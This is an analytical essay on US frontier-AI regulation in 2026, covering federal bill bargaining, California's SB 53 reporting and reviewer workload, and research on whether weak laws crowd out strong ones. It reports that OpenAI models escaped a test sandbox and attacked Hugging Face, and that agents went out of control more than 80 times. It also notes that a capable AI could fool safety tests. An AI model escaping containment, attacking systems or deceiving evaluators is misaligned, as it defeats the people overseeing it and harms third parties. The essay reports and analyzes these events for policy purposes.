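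On November 3, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the revision would replace the bill's preemption with "floor preemption," which would let more protective state laws survive. Politico reported that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

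Congress still had not passed a comprehensive AI law by December 2. The AI measure with the best prospects in the closing session was a set of limits on chip exports to China, which leaders of both parties wanted to add to the annual defense bill. That bill passes nearly every year, so it gets floor time more reliably than most bills. A scandal involving the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, strengthened the push, and committees scheduled hearings with him for early December.

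The new Congress won't necessarily have more room on its agenda for AI safety. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes rival proposals, including a ban on superintelligence and a requirement that companies be able to shut down their systems. Legislators also want to deal with data centers, jobs and cybersecurity. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI panel because it would take issues away from their committees.

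### When waiting pays

A group that has to accept or reject a deal can compare two numbers. Let v be the value of the deal now, measured against leaving the law as it is. Let w be the value of a better deal, q the chance of getting it, and d the cost of the delay, such as harm from an incident that the first deal would have prevented. Accepting is worth v. Waiting is worth q × w − d. So waiting pays when:

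q > (v + d) / w

With invented values of 4 for the current deal, 10 for the better one and 1 for the loss from delay, q must exceed (4 + 1)/10, or 50%. Different assumptions can change that threshold a lot.

| Assumption | Chance of the better deal needed for waiting to pay |
|---|---|
| Original values | 50% |
| Delay costs 3 instead of 1 | 70% |
| If the better deal never comes, new state laws worth 2 pass anyway | 37.5% |
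| Waiting carries a 10% risk that opponents pass a worse law, worth −5 | 55% |
| Accepting leaves a 20% chance of upgrading to the better deal, at no further cost | 62% |
| The current deal is worth −1 | Any chance above zero |

The last row matches Bullock's view of the June draft as written. If a deal does more harm than good, there is no reason to accept it, even if the better one is unlikely. Leicht thought the safety gains were real, so for him the decision depended on q and d. ARI's idea of a better deal was also more ambitious. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* argues that no existing law or proposal requires developers' safety practices to be adequate for the risks, and a law with that requirement might be worth much more than 10.

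The row about upgrading covers Kingdon's spillover. Accepting a first law becomes more attractive if it builds a coalition for the next one. If legislators lose interest after the first law, the chance of an upgrade falls toward zero and the threshold returns to 50%.

Rejecting a deal also risked a worse law, because other groups could still make a deal of their own. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz warned that opponents of state regulation might use the last weeks of the Republican Congress to pass preemption with only some transparency in exchange.

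The formula assumes that accepting the deal makes it law, but an advocacy group can only make passage a little more likely. Suppose q is 30%, so waiting is worth 2 and the deal is worth 4. If the group's support raises the deal's chance of passing by 5 percentage points, supporting it gains 5% of the 2-unit difference, or 0.1 units. Leicht thought the draft was very unlikely to pass, so he worried less about losing it than about how the ads would affect other politicians.

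Groups can also bargain instead of accepting a draft or waiting. The largest cut in the scope of preemption came within seven weeks of the June draft, before any election. It is hard to know who deserves the credit, because some critics attacked the draft while others suggested amendments, and Peters credited researchers, experts and civil society groups in general. The attacks may have made the sponsors more willing to change the draft, but the sponsors also needed someone to tell them which changes would win support.

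### Whether the midterms vindicate waiting

Some evidence supports the groups that held out in June. Preemption has become narrower, the proposed safety rules have become stronger, and a party more favorable to state regulation is about to control Congress. The better deal in the formula has now been proposed, though not enacted.

It isn't law, though. Senate Democrats will need at least four Republican votes to reach 60, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. His administration has spent a year trying to override state AI laws. Floor preemption makes the deal more valuable to safety groups but could also make it less likely to pass, because Republicans and the industry would lose most of what they wanted from the trade.

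Even if Trump signed Trahan's version next year, that would not prove that waiting had been the right choice in June, because a bad bet can still win. Suppose the groups put the chance of a better law at 60% and their critics put it at 30%, and an observer finds the two estimates equally believable. If the law passes, the observer should think the groups' estimate twice as likely to be right as the critics'. There would still be a one-in-three chance that the critics' estimate was right, in which case, with the invented values above, accepting would have been the better choice.

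The summer's incidents complicate the judgment further because they helped make voters and legislators care about AI safety, which raised the chance of a stronger law. But incidents like these are also among the harms of waiting. If one had killed a large number of people, Congress might have passed a very strict law within weeks, but nobody would have called the delay a success.

It would be fairer to judge the groups by what they knew in June. They knew that the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against blocking state laws, that several states were acting, and that the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. These facts gave them good reason to expect better terms, but weaker reason to expect a better bill to become law under a divided government. If the groups wrote down in June what law they expected, by when and with what probability, those forecasts would be much better evidence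 of their judgment than the election result.

### What a measure costs inside a larger bill

A transparency rule has little downside by itself, but Congress votes on the whole bill that contains it. In the earlier invented example, a transparency law was worth 2 units if AI is controllable and 5 if it may escape control. Suppose it can pass only in a bill that overrides state laws, and that those laws would have been worth 1 unit in the first case and 7 in the second. The bill's net value is then 1 if AI is controllable and −2 if it may escape control. Passed this way, the transparency law is no longer no-regret in the weak sense, though it would be as a separate law.

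Some people would not consider preemption a drawback. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions, but a legislator who believed even part of it would see preemption as a benefit if AI is controllable, and might value the combined bill more than the transparency rule alone.

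Floor preemption would restore most of the rule's original value, because states could keep any law that did more. But a legislator should compare how likely this version is to pass with how likely the version that overrides stronger state laws is to pass. If the floor version is worth 5 units and has a 20% chance of passing, its expected value is 1 unit. If the overriding version is worth −2 units, its expected value is negative however likely it is to pass.

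Small measures can also get weaker, or disappear, as a larger bill changes. Senator Chuck Grassley's separate whistleblower bill, which Bullock considers the gold standard, would protect AI employees who report serious dangers even when no law has been broken. The June draft had a much narrower version of these protections, and ARI complained that the FRONTIER Act gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Supporters of whistleblower protection could work for Grassley's bill and hope for floor time, or ask Trahan to add its protections to hers and accept whatever preemption her bill contained.

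## Regulator attention: who reads the reports

Under a transparency law, companies send documents to a government office, where someone has to read them. California's frontier transparency law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists its requirements. Large developers must publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year, publish a transparency report before releasing a new model, and send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

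Each filing creates work for the office at four steps.

| Step | What the staff have to do | What happens if nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| Receive | Log each filing and notice when one is late | Nobody notices a company that files nothing |
| Judge | Compare the filing with the company's promises and with what other companies do | A thin safety plan counts the same as a thorough one |
| Ask | Write follow-up questions and recognize an evasive answer | The company's first account is the only one |
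| Act | Warn others, refer a case to lawyers, or propose a change in the law | The report has no effect |

The first step is mostly clerical. The others need people who understand frontier models, and companies compete hard to hire those people.

### California's first year

The filings go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), through a portal that its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes. The office also works on earthquake warnings, 911 calls and positioning fire crews before wildfires. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, it already had 23 unfinished after-action reports, which draw lessons from past disasters, and some dated from 2017. This backlog shows that an emergency office can leave its reviews unfinished for years, but it is weak evidence about how the office handles AI filings, because different people may read those.

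It is hard to tell how many filings have arrived. Cal OES must report to the legislature each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the first report is due on January 1, 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). The public can't get the incident reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025), but lawmakers and the governor can see them, possibly redacted.

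In July, OpenAI disclosed the best-known incident of the year, in which two models broke out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and software. The state said this did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

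Attorney General Rob Bonta then opened an investigation, subpoenaed OpenAI, and sued the company on November 16. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than the company had made public. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

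CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes the claims as public nuisance and unfair competition. Both claims rest on general laws much older than SB 53. So the most alarming number of the year came from investigators who could demand answers, after OpenAI had announced an attack. More reviewers at Cal OES would not have helped if the law didn't require OpenAI to file anything about it.

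### Judging a safety plan

Bullock noted that xAI's safety framework is cursory but complies with SB 53. More readers wouldn't have improved it either. According to a California Legislature analysis, the law only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, so reviewers have no standard for judging a vague framework.

The framework is public, so outsiders can read and criticize it. Winter and Bullock count this as an advantage of public disclosure, because academics, advocacy groups and rival companies add their own scrutiny to the government's. Incident reports and the quarterly risk summaries are confidential, so reviewing them falls almost entirely to the state's own staff, even though these filings are the most likely to contain something the public doesn't know.

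Illinois has tried to get a second opinion by requiring audits. Its law requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and follow generally accepted standards, but gives no agency explicit power to write rules defining those terms. Bullock thinks the law is well drafted but that the state government lacks the ability to run a technical audit program for companies based elsewhere. New York's Department of Financial Services can write some rules, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise California software companies as closely as the US Commerce Department could. These are predictions, and a good state program could prove them wrong.

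Auditors can do much of the reading, but someone has to check the auditors. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluation group METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. A panel appointed by Governor Newsom recommended in November that California license auditors and consider having the state assign them to companies, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports. These changes would make the audits more independent, but the state would need staff who can tell a good auditor from a bad one.

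### An illustration in reviewer hours

Suppose six large developers file reports under a law like California's, and a reviewer has 1,500 hours a year to read them and follow up. All the numbers in this example are invented, because California has not yet published official ones.

| Filing | Number per year | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | 6 | 60 | 360 |
| Transparency report | 24 | 15 | 360 |
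| Summary of internal risks | 24 | 20 | 480 |
| Incident report | 12 | 80 | 960 |
| All filings | 66 | | 2,160 |

Two reviewers have 3,000 hours between them, so they can do this work properly and have 840 hours left over.

Newsom ordered state agencies in September to recommend how companies could report "a range of loss-of-control incidents," according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). If the legislature closes the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed, the number of incident reports could rise from 12 to 120. That increase is plausible, since one company has admitted to more than 80 incidents. Reviewing 120 incident reports would take 9,600 hours, bringing the total review time to 10,800 hours, or about seven reviewers' work.

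If the office still has two reviewers, they spend 1,200 hours on the other filings and have 1,800 left for incidents. They could spend 15 hours on each report instead of 80, which might be enough to summarize the company's account but not to test it. Or they could skim each report for 3 hours, which takes 360 hours in total and leaves enough time to fully investigate the 18 most worrying ones.

Suppose ten of the 120 reports point to a serious danger. If the reviewers chose 18 reports at random, they would catch one or two of the ten on average. If they were good at spotting warning signs, they might catch all ten. So the value of the wider reporting rule depends heavily on the skill of whoever skims the reports. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists the triage of incident information as one of the design choices that will shape California's approach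 for years.

The panel's proposal to cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours would add to reviewers' workload. The state would hear sooner about attacks that are still going on, which could matter a great deal. But after two days a company often won't know why its model misbehaved, so reviewers would have to read the first report, ask questions, and read at least one more.

Even so, the wider rule could be worth having with only two reviewers. They would do 18 investigations instead of 12, and the state would learn of incidents that companies might otherwise never have disclosed. The rule isn't worth having if the extra reports cause reviewers to miss a serious one that they would have studied closely under the narrower rule.

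### How one duty crowds out another

The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner studied this problem across American government in *The Politics of Attention* (2005). A government can follow many subjects at once by giving each to a different office, but difficult or newly urgent matters go to a small number of leaders, who can deal with only a few at a time. Leaders therefore tend to neglect a problem while warning signs accumulate, then give it a burst of attention, often after a dramatic event.

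California's response to the Hugging Face attack fits that pattern. Between September and November, Newsom signed laws on AI auditors and gave state agencies two months to write recommendations, while Bonta pursued OpenAI. The people doing this work had other work to do before the attack. The response may well have been the best use of their time, but whatever they put off should count against it, even though it won't appear in any AI budget.

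Regulators can take on a new duty without neglecting old ones if they get enough new staff. California is adding duties quickly. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes two of the laws that Newsom signed, one creating a framework for independent audits and the other a state registry of auditors. The panel also wants the state to set safety standards, check that developers can shut down their models, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. If one small group of experts has to do all of this, checking auditors' independence will leave them less time to read incident reports.

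The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that houses CAISI, makes similar trade-offs with money. Its laboratory programs received about $13 million less for fiscal year 2026 than for the year before. NIST (2026) told its advisers that it would protect priorities such as emerging technology and cybersecurity and spread the reduction over the rest of its work. The protected programs may deserve the money more, but an evaluation of those programs alone would miss the larger cuts that protecting them imposes on the others.

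### What national agencies have to spend

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts CAISI's funding for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million. Congress appropriated $10 million of that, and the rest comes from a government technology loan that covers only 2025 and 2026. IFP estimates that even a limited version of the center, running basic evaluations and writing baseline standards, would need $26 million a year. Obernolte thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, and his June draft with Trahan would have authorized that much.

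Winter and Bullock estimate that the UK's AI Security Institute has roughly ten times CAISI's funding, and they think even that is far too little. The European AI Office has more to read than any American state. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies write a detailed safety framework and a separate report on how each model complies with it, and they must send some of these documents to the office.

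Even with a bigger budget, regulators need time to hire experts. Winter and Bullock say that the EU and the US are both struggling to fill important AI positions, because private companies can pay many times a government salary and official hiring is slow. The 18 people listed as the Carnegie report's writers and advisers are one small example of this competition. They include some of the people who know SB 53 best, and one has since gone to Cal OES, a California state agency, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI.

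### The case for building capacity anyway

The best reply to all this follows from Winter and Bullock's strategy in *Radical Optionality*, and it is that governments should increase regulators' capacity to pay attention if they lack it. Reporting rules, whistleblower channels and model testing also give an agency practice before an emergency, so its response may be less heavy-handed.

Winter and Bullock cite a federal reporting rule, which the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned, as an example of how little such measures need to burden companies. They say the rule would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. The companies suggested changes to the details but did not object to the basic idea.

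People with very different politics want more capacity. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* calls on Congress to authorize CAISI and increase its funding. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in January that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Winter and Bullock think optimists and pessimists should agree on building capacity even if they later disagree about how to use it.

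This is a strong case for paying for more staff but a weaker one for adding duties, because it mainly measures the burden on the sender. An email that a company writes in an afternoon could take a federal reviewer weeks to check. Nearly all the measures on Winter and Bullock's list also need the same kind of employee, someone with the technical knowledge to read reports, assess what whistleblowers say, test models and write security standards. In the US, much of that work would probably go to CAISI.

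Winter and Bullock think the stakes justify almost any spending, even on a measure with a 95% chance of being useless. That is plausible for money, since the federal government can easily find another $100 million, but it would struggle to find another hundred people who can evaluate a frontier model. If an expert spends a year on a measure with a 5% chance of being useful, the government loses the other work that expert would have done that year.

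### Experts now or experts later

Building review capacity also takes up reviewers' time. Suppose an agency has ten expert reviewers, and three of them spend a year recruiting and training six more. The agency has seven people reviewing filings in the first year and sixteen in the second. It loses three reviewer-years of work in the first year and gains six in each later year, so it makes up the loss 18 months after the training begins. If half of the new reviewers leave for industry as soon as they finish training, making up the loss takes two years.

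Whether the agency should train new reviewers therefore depends on when it will need its experts most. Bullock thinks AI might have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. Training is clearly right if the crisis comes in five years, but if it comes in nine months, the agency would have done better to keep all ten experts reviewing filings. It could call the three trainers back in an emergency, but they would have missed most of a year's reports, possibly including the one that contained the warning.

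So capacity-building is no-regret in the weak sense for nearly everyone who trusts the government to use it properly. It isn't quite no-regret in the strict sense, because in some futures the same experts would have done more good by reading this year's reports.

### Capacity that changes hands

A government can also redirect an agency after building it. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) sent a letter to two senior White House officials about reports that someone had directed CAISI to stop publishing the results of its tests on frontier models. If those reports are right, the center could have kept all its expertise while the public lost access to its findings. Outside researchers could then no longer have examined the results alongside the government, and that extra scrutiny was one of the main arguments for disclosure.

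Powers are easier to misuse than expertise. Winter and Bullock cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government used powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish an American company over a contract negotiation. They left broader emergency powers off their list for this reason. They see little danger in an agency that is very good at testing models, and they rely on Congress and the White House to oversee it.

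Budd's letter is an example of that oversight. It also shows a weakness in relying on the White House for oversight, since the pressure on an agency may come from the White House itself. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that putting CAISI into law would help protect it from political influence and might make it easier to recruit people who want stable jobs. A statute could go further and require CAISI to publish its findings, except for dangerous details. This would take little extra staff time because the testing would already be done, although someone would still have to decide what was too dangerous to release.

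Winter and Bullock also suggest a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. These experts would keep their jobs until the government needed them, so they would spend less time away from other work. But many of them would work for the companies whose models had caused the emergency. The government would need rules about conflicts of interest before it called anyone in, and enough experts of its own to recognize bad advice.

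## Whether a weak law helps or hinders a stronger one

A weak AI law may make a stronger one easier to pass, because an agency, legal definitions and a precedent already exist. It may instead hinder a stronger law, because people assume that someone is now dealing with the problem.

These indirect effects could easily matter more than the law's direct ones. In the earlier invented example, if AI may escape control, a transparency law that lowers the chance of strict licensing by 12.5 percentage points does no good overall. If it raised that chance by the same amount, it would do twice as much good as its direct effects alone.

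### Reasons to expect either effect

Some people want an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe. They doubt that weak laws do much by themselves. An AI able to kill everyone could probably fool a safety test, and most leading companies already publish safety frameworks.

But weak laws can supply things that a strict law would need. A government can't restrict large training runs without knowing who is doing them, so a disclosure rule that achieves little on its own may be a necessary first step. Whistleblower protection and published test results make it more likely that the public will hear about frightening behavior before a disaster, which might persuade governments to act. Bullock makes a similar case for the federal draft of June 2026, arguing that even if the Commerce Department enforced it poorly at first, officials would already have the legal powers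 once they had the will to use them.

The main worry is regulation fatigue, in which legislators who have just passed one set of rules ask why they need another. Weak laws can also lower standards. A company that must follow whatever safety framework it publishes has a reason to publish one that promises very little. An organization that calls for a global halt while campaigning for transparency rules may also leave some listeners unsure what it wants.

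How much supporting a weak law takes away from stronger ones depends on the kind of support. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were not competing with stricter bills, so publicly endorsing them took nothing away from a better one, and many groups that mostly work on stronger measures did endorse them. A group that spends months of staff time on a weak bill has less time for stronger ones. Someone who fears extinction might therefore welcome every weak law that passes but put most of their own effort into strong laws, which they consider much better. That would be a mistake if weak laws reliably led to strong ones, but in the past only some have.

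### Small requests before large ones

Psychologists have long studied a simple version of the hopeful theory. In a "foot-in-the-door" experiment, a researcher asks some people for a small favor, such as signing a petition, and later asks them for a large one. Other people get only the large request. If the technique works, the first group agrees to it more often.

*Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research*, a 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues, combined the results of many such experiments. The evidence was mixed, and in some experiments people who got the small request first were less likely to agree to the large one. Another meta-analysis, *Sequential‐Request Persuasive Strategies*, found a correlation of only 0.17 between getting the small request first and agreeing to the large one, even under the best conditions. Psychologists call that small, but it isn't trivial. If half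 of all participants agreed to the large request, it would mean that 58.5% of those who got the small request first agreed, compared with 41.5% of the others.

The time between the two requests made no difference, which is encouraging for laws that pass years apart. The same analysis covered the opposite technique, "door-in-the-face," in which the researcher makes a large request, gets a refusal and then makes a smaller one. Its effect was about as small and appeared only when the second request came soon after the first. California's experience looks more like this technique, since SB 53 passed the year after the governor vetoed the stricter SB 1047.

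Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, argues that the results are mixed because a small request sets off several psychological processes at once, and the outcome depends on which are strongest. People who agree to the request may start to see themselves as supporters of the cause and want to act consistently, but they may also resent the pressure and resist.

Legislators face pressures that these participants did not. A recorded vote for a transparency law might make a legislator want to be consistent, but it also gives them something to point to when voters ask what they have done about AI.

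### When an easy option is available

Experiments on climate policy test the pessimistic theory more directly. In 2019, researchers described two policies to members of the public. One was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The other was a "nudge," a policy that steers people without forcing them, which would enroll households in renewable electricity plans unless they opted out. The tax would cut emissions far more, but people would feel its cost.

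Participants imagined they were policymakers. Some could pass the tax or do nothing, while others could pass the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Support for the tax was 70% in the first group and 55% in the second, even though nobody had to give up the tax to get the nudge. Later experiments varied the description of the tax, the subject of the nudge, or the order in which people decided.

| Experiment | Support for the tax alone, or when it came first | Support when the nudge was also available, or came first |
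|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat of the first experiment | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat, with the tax's costs spelled out | 46% | 38% |
| Costs spelled out, new participants | 45% | 26% |
| The same, but with a nudge about retirement savings | 44% | 44% |
| Deciding on one policy, then the other | 61% | 43% |
| The same, with graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |

The differences in the second and third rows could be due to chance, but the effect is clear when all the climate experiments are combined. The retirement nudge made no difference, so people weren't just reluctant to choose two policies. Considering the tax first did not make people any less keen on the nudge. The researchers attribute the effect to false hope that the nudge could solve the problem cheaply. Participants generally rated the nudge at least as effective as the tax.

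The last experiment tested ways to remove the effect. Support for the tax was 70% when the tax came first and 60% when the nudge came first. When the researchers added that the nudge would reduce total emissions only slightly, support for the tax rose to 72%. When they instead said that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes, support rose to 73%. Neither message significantly changed support for the nudge.

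Raimi (2021) reviewed this and related research in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* and concluded that such effects are often small. Raimi also concluded that campaigners can avoid them by being accurate about how much a measure achieves, choosing measures that resemble the stronger policy, and presenting both as steps toward the same goal. For SB 53, being accurate would mean telling people that the law makes companies disclose their safety plans but doesn't ensure that those plans are adequate.

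### Companies that act first

AI companies published safety frameworks before any law required them to, so experiments on voluntary action by companies are also relevant. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested how voters, environmental activists and government officials responded to voluntary environmental programs. Fairly modest programs made all three groups less likely to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

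Later researchers had trouble finding the same effect among the public. For *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (ESG refers to companies' environmental, social and governance efforts), Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023) ran two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans. In the first, learning about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no significant effect on support for bottle-deposit laws. The second was about insecticides that harm bees, which they chose because opinions on the issue might shift easily. Learning about Walmart's efforts *raised* support for regulation by about 3 points on a 100-point scale.

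That small change seems to combine two opposing effects. Participants who read about Walmart's efforts thought the company was less likely to oppose regulation, which was associated with more support for regulation. They also thought someone was already fixing the problem, which was associated with less support. Kim and colleagues then repeated the earlier test in which a whole industry acts, and found no effect in the full sample and a drop of less than two points among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information.

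The climate research has also produced conflicting results. In *Costly Distractions*, Hagmann, Liao and colleagues (2023) report experiments with 1,800 people in which learning about policies aimed at individual behavior made participants more likely to propose such policies themselves and to hold individuals responsible for the problem. They call this an "attentional opportunity cost," because people can think about only so many solutions at once. But in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025) showed 303 Iranians and more than 900 Australians different mixes of individual and government measures, and found that the mix did not affect support for government action. They suggest that the earlier result may have come from asking participants to think up policies just after reading about similar ones.

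For AI, these experiments give more reason to worry about officials than about voters. A carbon tax costs voters money, so they have a motive to believe that something cheaper will do. Strict AI rules would fall mainly on companies, so voters have less reason to prefer an easy alternative, but legislators who dread a fight with the industry have plenty. There is less evidence on officials, but it suggests that they are affected too. Support for the carbon tax fell about as much among the policy graduates as among the public, and more than half of the graduates had worked in roles that influenced policy. Malhotra and colleagues also found the effect among government officials. The later studies that found little or no effect tested only the public.

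### How climate laws became stricter

Climate policy also has a history of weak measures followed by strong ones. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, studied the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. They found that countries consistently adopted other climate policies before carbon pricing.

This fits the hopeful theory, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the working-paper version, *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (2022), examined countries that eventually adopted a national carbon price. Suppose that 40 countries pass weak climate laws and 10 of them go on to adopt a carbon price. A researcher who looked only at those 10 would find that a weak law came first every time, even though most weak laws were not followed by a carbon price.

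Research on why sequences work is more useful. According to the theory, governments start with policies that create benefits, such as subsidies for solar power. The subsidies make clean technology cheaper and create companies that profit from it, and those companies then lobby for stricter rules. Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy*, looked for a similar effect among voters. They surveyed Swiss voters just before a national vote on climate law in June 2021 and asked them to judge carbon prices with different designs. Voters were more willing to accept higher carbon prices if they thought earlier climate policies had worked. Those who lived near more charging stations for electric cars were also more willing to accept higher prices in transport, where they had an alternative.

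The survey randomly varied the carbon prices, but it couldn't randomly assign people's opinions of past policies or the number of charging stations nearby. People who already favored climate action may have viewed earlier policies more favorably as a result.

Even if the theory is right about climate, AI transparency laws start with paperwork rather than benefits, and voters may never see the result. But a few groups do gain from them. Audit requirements create work for auditing firms, which might then lobby for more auditing, much as solar companies lobbied for carbon prices. Companies that already have careful safety practices may also want the law to hold careless competitors to the same standard. By this reasoning, an audit law is a better first step than a law that only requires disclosure, because it creates an industry with an interest in the next law.

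### Protection that invites more risk

A measure can also make a later disaster worse by making people feel safe. In *The dynamics of vulnerability*, Dilling, Daly and colleagues (2015) examined the common advice that preparing for today's weather is a "no regrets" way to prepare for climate change. They argued that such preparations help now but may not be enough later, and can sometimes leave a community more vulnerable.

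Flood defenses are a familiar case. Suppose a river floods 100 houses once a decade, and the town builds a levee that the river overtops only once a century. If no one builds more houses there, the levee prevents nine floods out of ten. But the land now looks safe, so people build on it. Once there are more than 1,000 houses behind the levee, the average damage per century is higher than before, and it all comes in one flood. The levee might still be worth building, because the new residents get somewhere to live, but it is no longer obviously a no-regret policy.

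A transparency law might have a similar effect if customers and investors took it as a sign that AI was under control. Hospitals, banks and power companies might then rely on AI more heavily, so a failure would do more harm.

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne took this kind of reasoning much further in *AI Safety* (2024), subtitled *A Climb to Armageddon?* They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for some chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so giving it to her could turn a few broken bones into a death. Their argument about AI has four premises:

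1. AI will eventually suffer a safety failure, such as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make matters worse.

If all four premises are true, people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a philosophical puzzle, in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a very implausible conclusion. They challenge readers to say which premise is wrong. They don't object to safety measures in general. Sterilizing surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make the instruments more dangerous over time.

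An optimist would reject the first premise, arguing that safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment. They add that near-perfect safety requires great precision while destruction requires none, and that even a brief lapse could be catastrophic once AI is powerful enough.

How much the first premise matters depends on how much worse a later failure would be. Suppose that, without a safety measure, a failure is certain and does 10 units of harm. With the measure, a failure would come later and do 30 units of harm, but it might never happen. The measure is worth taking if the chance of failure falls below one in three. If the later failure would do 10,000 units of harm, the chance has to fall below one in a thousand. So the worse someone expects a later failure to be, the more confident they need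 to be in the safety measure.

Another reply challenges the second premise by proposing measures that limit the damage from a failure. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this would be enough against a very powerful AI, but they concede that some measures both help prevent failures and limit the harm when one occurs. Handles fixed to the cliff, for example, would make the climb safer and give the climber something to grab if she fell. Incident reports might work this way, since a government that learns early of a dangerous model can warn others before more harm occurs.

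The most persuasive reply is that the argument covers only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. People should save the village, even though the first successful attack would then fall on the town and be much larger. Letting an early AI disaster happen would help only if it prevented a later, larger one. Cappelen and colleagues answer that it might, just as losing the village might lead the town to protect itself better. But then the case for allowing the early disaster depends on later safety measures working, which is awkward for an argument against safety measures.

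Their point about funding is more relevant to weak laws. If AI seems safe, it may attract more investment, and dangerous systems may arrive sooner. A transparency law could contribute to this, but it could also deter investors by forcing companies to disclose bad news. The argument gives no reason to oppose a law that stops AI from becoming more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible conclusions. Someone convinced by the argument would have a reason to prefer a strong law to a weak one, but could still support a weak law that made the strong one more likely.

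### From California to Congress

American AI laws have grown stronger since 2025, at least on paper.

| Measure | What it added |
|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Published safety frameworks and incident reports |
| RAISE Act, New York | Similar rules, plus some power for a state agency to fill in details |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Illinois | Similar rules, plus independent audits |
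| Federal draft, June 2026 | Federal minimum standards and licensed auditors |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 (not passed) | Emergency orders to suspend a model |
| California laws, September 2026 | A framework for independent audits and a registry of auditors |

According to Bullock, the transparency provisions of the three state laws are substantially identical, and some of those in the June draft came "almost verbatim" from SB 53. Bullock also writes that the state laws were always meant as a foundation for later efforts.

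This record rules out the strongest version of regulation fatigue, in which one weak law ends interest in the subject. California passed further AI safety laws about a year after SB 53. The copying also shows that SB 53 influenced the text of later bills. It probably saved their drafters time and made it harder for companies to claim that the rules were unworkable, since the companies were already following those rules in California.

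But a law can shape a later bill's wording without making that bill more likely to pass, and other events could explain why legislators wanted stronger rules. The Mythos announcement, which helped persuade Trahan to co-sponsor the federal draft, also changed minds in the Trump administration. After months of dismissing national security worries about AI, senior officials considered requiring developers to get a license before releasing a model, as drug companies need approval for a new drug. California's September laws followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Legislators might have responded to these events the same way if SB 53 had never passed.

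Without SB 53, California would have had no frontier safety law when the Hugging Face attack happened, and an alarmed legislature might have passed something much stricter. Or it might have spent a year arguing over definitions that SB 53 settled. Nobody can observe what would have happened, and three states with nearly the same transparency rules don't provide three independent tests.

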